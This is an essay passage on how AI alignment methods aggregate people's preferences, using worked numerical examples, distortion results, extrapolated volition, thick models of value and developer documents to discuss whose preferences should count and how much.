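With only two options, the Borda count is a majority vote, which ignores how strong each preference is. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from families with high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are American aid for students from poorer families. Suppose 80 users each want to leave this information out with a strength of 1, and 20 each want it included with a strength of 30. Adding up the strengths favours including it by 600 to 80, but the chatbot learns from the users' comparisons to leave it out, because 80 of the 100 users prefer that.

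A better measure of preference strength would be enough to correct this, without giving education special weight as an urgent need. It would work equally well if the minority's strong preference were for information about chess scholarships.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that pooling ranks responses by average utility if people's departures from the average follow the same random pattern for every response and satisfy a mild further condition. But no method can always recover average utility from reports of which option each person prefers. For example, if 60 people choose A and 40 choose B, their answers are the same whether the 40 prefer B slightly or very strongly.

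### How far the result can be from the best total

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss by dividing the highest average utility a system could have achieved by the average utility it does achieve. They call the worst case of this ratio "distortion". A distortion of 1 means nothing is lost, and a distortion of 2 means people may get as little as half the average utility they could have had.

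They assume that each response has a utility between 0 and 1 for each person. People's choices follow the usual formula for learning rewards from comparisons, except that a number β multiplies the difference in utility, so a higher β makes choices follow utilities more closely. If β is 5, someone for whom A is worth 1 and B is worth 0 chooses A about 99 per cent of the time. When each person makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

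(β ÷ 2) × (1 + e^−β) ÷ (1 − e^−β)

When β is 5, this limit is about 2.5, so in the worst case people get about 40 per cent of the best achievable average. A method called Nash learning, which searches for a mixture of responses that no other mixture would beat in head-to-head comparisons, reaches the limit. When β is large, the standard method's distortion is at least about β, roughly twice the limit. Developers usually keep the trained system close to the original model, and under that restriction the standard method's worst-case distortion can grow exponentially with β.

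These are worst cases, and real populations may do much better. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, 2026) used ratings of four coffees from 3,369 people. They simulated one comparison per person, then used the ratings to check how well the results served six overlapping groups, including the whole population and groups defined by age or expertise. When Nash learning chose one mixture of coffees for everyone, the worst-served group had an average ratio of 1.28. When the method could serve groups differently, the ratio fell to 1.08. Giving everyone a coffee at random scored 1.12, better than the single mixture, because the methods that served everybody the same mixture raised overall welfare but lowered it for several groups.

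Another remedy is to ask each person the same question more than once. Suppose 60 people prefer A by 0.3 and 40 prefer B by 0.6. The sum favours B, because 40 × 0.6 = 24 is greater than 60 × 0.3 = 18. But if β is 10 and everyone answers once, about 57 per cent of the answers favour A. If everyone answers many times, those who prefer A will choose B about once in 21 answers, while those who prefer B will choose A about once in 400. The second group's greater consistency shows that their preference is stronger.

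Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, prove that repeated comparisons can recover the ranking by average utility. The number of repetitions needed grows only with the logarithm of 1 divided by the smallest gap between options, so each halving of the gap adds roughly the same number of repetitions. Existing data often lack these repetitions. Aiyer and Shao cite a dataset from LM Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, with 240,000 votes from about 90,000 users.

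However, the method assumes that β is known and the same for everyone. If Faruk answers carelessly, his preferences will look weak even if he cares a great deal. Comparing the strength of his preferences with Emily's therefore still depends on an assumption that doesn't come from either person's ranking. People may also remember their earlier answers and repeat them, but the proof requires each answer to be independent of earlier ones.

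### Sixty people who are wrong about a diet

Even if we measure the strength of preferences better, we still have to decide which ones to count. Suppose a public canteen's AI system has to choose one menu for 100 people, each of whom wants to be healthy with a strength of 10. Sixty prefer diet A because they believe it is healthier, and the other forty prefer diet B. In this example, the sixty are mistaken, because A gives each person a 50 per cent chance of good health and B gives an 80 per cent chance.

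A vote favours A by 60 to 40. But the people want either diet only as a means, so we should count their preference for health and use the true probabilities:

- Diet A: 100 × 0.5 × 10 = 500
- Diet B: 100 × 0.8 × 10 = 800

B is better, even for the 60 who voted against it. The designers can reach this conclusion without thinking that health is a better thing to want than anything else. If all 100 people wanted to be as thin as possible for a film role, the same reasoning would favour whichever diet made them thinner.

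The designers have to be right about the facts and about what people want. If the 60 also enjoy diet A for its own sake with a strength of x, A's total rises to 500 + 60x, and A is better if x is above 5. Some people may want to make their own decisions about food, even bad ones, and this preference counts too. Telling people that B is healthier will often be better than serving it without explanation, because they can then say whether the taste of A is worth the risk to them.

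### Sixty people who want to be entertained

Now suppose a town museum has a single AI guide, which must give everyone the same answers. Sixty visitors want entertaining answers and 40 want accurate ones. Each wants this for its own sake with a strength of 1, and nobody is mistaken about anything, so entertaining answers win by 60 to 40.

A designer says the wish for accuracy is deeper, and gives it a weight of w. Accurate answers then score 40w, so they win if w is above 1.5. But this time the designer can't point to a false belief. If she says the 40 care more, their preferences should have been given a strength above 1 to begin with. If she says preferences about truth are more fundamental as a class, we can ask why the 60 should accept this. If she says knowing about the past is worth more than laughing at it, she is appealing to objective value.

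She could note that accuracy helps people get other things they want. Suppose each of the 100 visitors has plans, such as exams or holidays, for which accurate answers are worth an extra 0.3. Accurate answers then score 40 + (100 × 0.3) = 70 and win without any weighting. Any benefit above 0.2 each would be enough. This is a good argument for accuracy in most real systems, since people rely on their answers for things such as medicine and money. But it depends on accuracy being useful, so it gives no reason to favour accuracy when a false story about a Roman vase would not affect anyone's plans.

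Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue for putting accuracy ahead of aggregated preferences. They want developers to aim for competence within the limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and to accommodate different values only above this "floor". They accept that the floor rules out a vast range of actual human preferences. They also argue that people say they want accurate answers but reward answers that agree with them. If 25 of the 60 visitors reward agreement but on reflection want accuracy more, the correct count is 65 to 35 in favour of accuracy.

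On that argument, the original count was wrong, and correcting it doesn't require a floor. The floor makes a difference only if most people want something else after we have measured their preferences properly. Kazeev and Phan describe it as expressing what people aspire to when they reflect, but this doesn't justify the floor if people reflect and still prefer to be entertained. In that case, the floor rests on goals that Kazeev and Phan themselves describe as objective.

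A designer can often avoid the choice. If the museum gave each visitor a headset, 60 could get entertaining answers and 40 accurate ones, which would satisfy all 100 preferences. The coffee study found a similar benefit from treating groups differently. Weighting one person's preferences against another's matters only when people have to share an outcome or when one person's answers affect someone else.

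### Extrapolating what humanity wants

Several proposals for AI systems would rank or correct people's preferences before combining them. The most ambitious is "coherent extrapolated volition", which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, described in 2004. He proposed that a very powerful AI system should act on what humanity would want if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were, and had grown up further together. It should act only where these extrapolated wishes agree. He wanted to keep the programmers from imposing their own values on everyone else.

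The conditions need different justifications. Knowing more would correct the 60 people who chose diet A without adding any values of its own. Being more the people we wished we were gives special authority to second-order preferences. This is acceptable if a person's overall ranking also gives them that authority, but not if it would make Jonas give up dancing because he is ashamed of enjoying it. Growing up further together could change what people want for its own sake, even if they had made no mistake. Even if the 60 museum visitors would have loved accuracy after a different childhood, we have no more reason to ignore what they want now than the 50 biographies gave us to ignore Hugo's wish for certificates. Enoch's objection to idealising preferences applies here.

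None of these conditions mentions accuracy or anything else people might prefer, so the proposal is formally neutral about the content of preferences. But nobody can observe the result of the extrapolation. If one team of programmers predicts that 90 of the 100 visitors would come to want accuracy and another predicts 30, each may be projecting its own tastes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention the proposal among several that appeal to what people would endorse on reflection, and say it is far from clear how to put such principles into practice. Requiring agreement limits the harm from such projection, but somebody then has to choose a default for cases where people's extrapolated wishes conflict.

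### Using people's preferences about their preferences

Stuart Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't reveal preferences. Armstrong later set out a plan for constructing one person's utility function. It starts from "partial preferences", the limited comparisons a person makes when she imagines particular situations. Where these conflict, the plan uses her second-order preferences, which Armstrong calls meta-preferences, to help decide how to combine them.

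Suppose Maya wants entertaining answers with a strength of 5 and accurate ones with a strength of 3, but wishes that her preference for entertainment counted for less. If the system halves the weight of that preference, it will favor accurate answers by 3 to 2.5. This weighting doesn't depend on the objective value of accuracy or entertainment, because it comes from Maya's wish and would work the same way if she wanted her preference for accuracy to count for less. But if Maya has an overall ranking of the two kinds of answer, the weight either corrects figures that misstated her ranking or overrules it, as with Ana's wish about her craving.

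The plan is most useful when Maya has no settled ranking and her meta-preference helps to complete one. Even then, the designers have to decide how much influence a meta-preference should have, because they can't work this out from her first-order preferences. Giving meta-preferences priority just because they are about other preferences would be arbitrary.

### Thick models of value

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that preference rankings contain too little information. If someone puts her career before her friends, the ranking looks the same whether she is ambitious or giving in to social pressure. They propose "thick models of value", which record how a person's values fit together and what justifies them. Such a model should separate lasting values from tastes, fads and addictions. In one version, values are criteria that are part of living well,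 so the model leaves out mere means, such as acquiring wealth.

Leaving out preferences for things wanted only as means passes the three-way test, since it stops us from counting one want twice, but leaving out tastes fails it. The 60 visitors' preference for entertainment may be only a taste, but they want entertainment for its own sake, and the theorist hasn't said why a taste should count for less than an equally strong wish for knowledge. An addiction may deserve less weight if the person wants to be rid of it, but then the reason comes from her own preferences.

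Edelman and colleagues reply that they constrain the form of values but not their content, much as a grammar constrains how sentences are built but not what people say. We can test this with the man who counts blades of grass. If he gives reasons for counting and has built his life around it, a purely formal model must record counting as one of his values. If the model excludes it because it isn't part of living well, the model relies on a judgment about which lives are good.

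They describe a procedure, developed by Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues, for asking the public instead. In one case, participants considered how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. In an interview, they moved from positions, such as telling her to follow the Bible, to the considerations behind them, such as whether she could talk to a mentor with more life experience. Participants then judged whether someone would become wiser by moving from one value to another, and the procedure combined these judgements to find the values the group considered wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win.

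With this procedure, the designers don't choose the weights, but the weights aren't based on how much people want things either. Someone can judge that accuracy is the wiser value and still want to be entertained, just as Emily can rate Latin above swimming and swim every summer. The procedure combines people's opinions about value, so a preference utilitarian can't use its results to measure preference satisfaction.

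Edelman and colleagues also argue that preference theorists rely on ideas about value without admitting it. We could ask someone to make infinitely many comparisons, and choosing among them requires some idea of what she might care about. They have a point, because a designer who never asks about friendship won't learn how much people want it. But a mistaken guess about which questions matter differs from a weight, because we can correct the guess by asking more questions. More answers from the 60 visitors would not show that their preference should count for less.

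### Developers' own documents

Anthropic's constitution for its AI model Claude, published in January 2026, distinguishes a user's immediate desires from her final goals, the deeper objectives behind her request. Someone who asks for help with one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should mention other bugs it notices. This approach treats the request largely as a means to the final goal, and it passes the three-way test as long as Claude is right about that goal.

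Under its constitution, Claude should also attend to users' long-term well-being. Whether this adds an objective value depends on what "well-being" means. Helping Maya stop relying on a chatbot for company serves her own preference if she wants to stop. But if she has thought about the consequences and is content to rely on it, discouraging her requires a reason other than her own preference.

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions mainly by who gives them. OpenAI's own rules come first, then instructions from businesses that build on its models, then instructions from users. It also tells models to consider the intention behind an instruction as well as its literal wording. OpenAI has to defend this ranking on grounds such as safety and responsibility, because the ranking doesn't imply that a company's preferences are more fundamental than a user's or that satisfying them does more good.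 The three-way test therefore doesn't directly apply.

Edelman and colleagues object to relying on written principles of this kind because the text doesn't determine how to apply them. Suppose a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam. A model instructed to be helpful could supply them, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without giving the answers. Choosing among these according to the student's preferences would require knowing whether he wants to pass, to understand the subject, or both.

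### Who should choose the weights?

Critics of ranking say that designers who call some preferences deeper are imposing their own values. This can easily happen, as in the museum guide, where a weight of 1.6 looks like a technical setting but overrides the preferences of 60 people. The risk is greater when a few companies make such choices for millions of users. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that trying to build one powerful system to serve humanity's combined preferences would be more likely to end in a "tyranny of creator values".

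Defenders answer that designers can't avoid choosing. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every objective for learning from preferences implicitly defines a rule for collective decisions. Kazeev and Phan say that treating disagreement as noise and averaging it away already assumes an answer to whose values matter. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes several goals a designer could pursue over the same set of possible effects on people, such as maximising total utility, giving people no reason to lie and limiting harm. Deciding to count equally doesn't settle the matter either. In the Pell Grants example, giving each person one vote favours leaving the information out, while giving each unit of preference strength equal weight favours including it.

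The defenders are right that no procedure is neutral in every respect, but this doesn't make all weights equally good. If each unit of strength counts equally, the same rule applies to the 60 and the 40 whatever they want, and the same group would prevail if they swapped preferences. With a weight of 1.6 on accuracy, a swap would change which group prevails, so a designer who uses that weight owes the 60 visitors an extra reason.

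Perhaps the public could supply one by agreeing on the weights. If all 100 visitors, including the 60, voted for a rule that favoured accuracy, the designer would no longer be imposing her own values. But the 60 might have voted for it because they want the museum to be accurate for other visitors' sake, which is a preference we forgot to count. Or they might think that a museum ought to tell the truth even though they would enjoy it less. In that case, the vote could give the museum a good reason to comply, based on fairness or democratic authority, but it wouldn't show that accuracy satisfies their preferences more.

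If a bare majority could set the weights, the 60 could vote to multiply their own preferences by ten. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) says that an existing process for drawing up an AI constitution from public input offers no formal guarantees and doesn't use established results about voting. Better procedures could protect minorities and discourage people from misreporting what they want, but someone would still have to decide which protections to include.

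### Agreed norms instead of a total

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that each AI system should follow norms suited to its role, rather than try to maximise combined preferences. The people the system affects would negotiate and agree on these norms. A self-driving car should obey the rules of the road, and a general assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant would learn what its user wants, admit when it is unsure, and help her make an informed choice without pretending to know which of two very different lives is better for her. It would also refuse to help her harm others.

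This works well in the diet case. A good assistant would tell the 60 people that B is healthier and let them decide, so it wouldn't have to guess how much they enjoy A. It also works when people can use different systems, since one group could agree on norms for an encyclopedia and another on norms for a comedy programme. Nobody has to rank accuracy against entertainment for all purposes, and people may find it easier to agree on a few rules than on a scale for comparing everyone's preferences.

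A preference utilitarian can support many of these norms without changing her theory. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves point out that a procedure for making decisions need not match the standard for judging the results. If a norm of accuracy for assistants satisfies people's preferences better overall than letting each system guess when a falsehood would be harmless, she has a reason to adopt it even if she gives the preference for accuracy no extra weight.

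The difficulty returns when people have to share a system and can't agree. Suppose the museum has no headsets and the visitors must negotiate. If the guide stays accurate until they reach a deal, the 40 can keep it that way by refusing every offer, and the 60 can do the same if it starts out entertaining. The starting point now partly determines whose preference prevails, as the weight did before, so a fair negotiation needs a fair starting point.

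Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that where people haven't actually agreed, a system could follow norms they would agree to. Designers would then have to predict a hypothetical agreement, and they may project their own values onto it as easily as onto humanity's extrapolated wishes. The proposal also draws on Scanlon's idea that we should be able to justify principles to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. To apply this, we need to know which objections are reasonable and which are strongest. Suppose a shared system must choose between Ada's food and Ben's monument, and each objects to losing. To work out which norms they would both accept, we first have to decide whether hunger gives Ada the stronger objection even though Ben wants his monument more.
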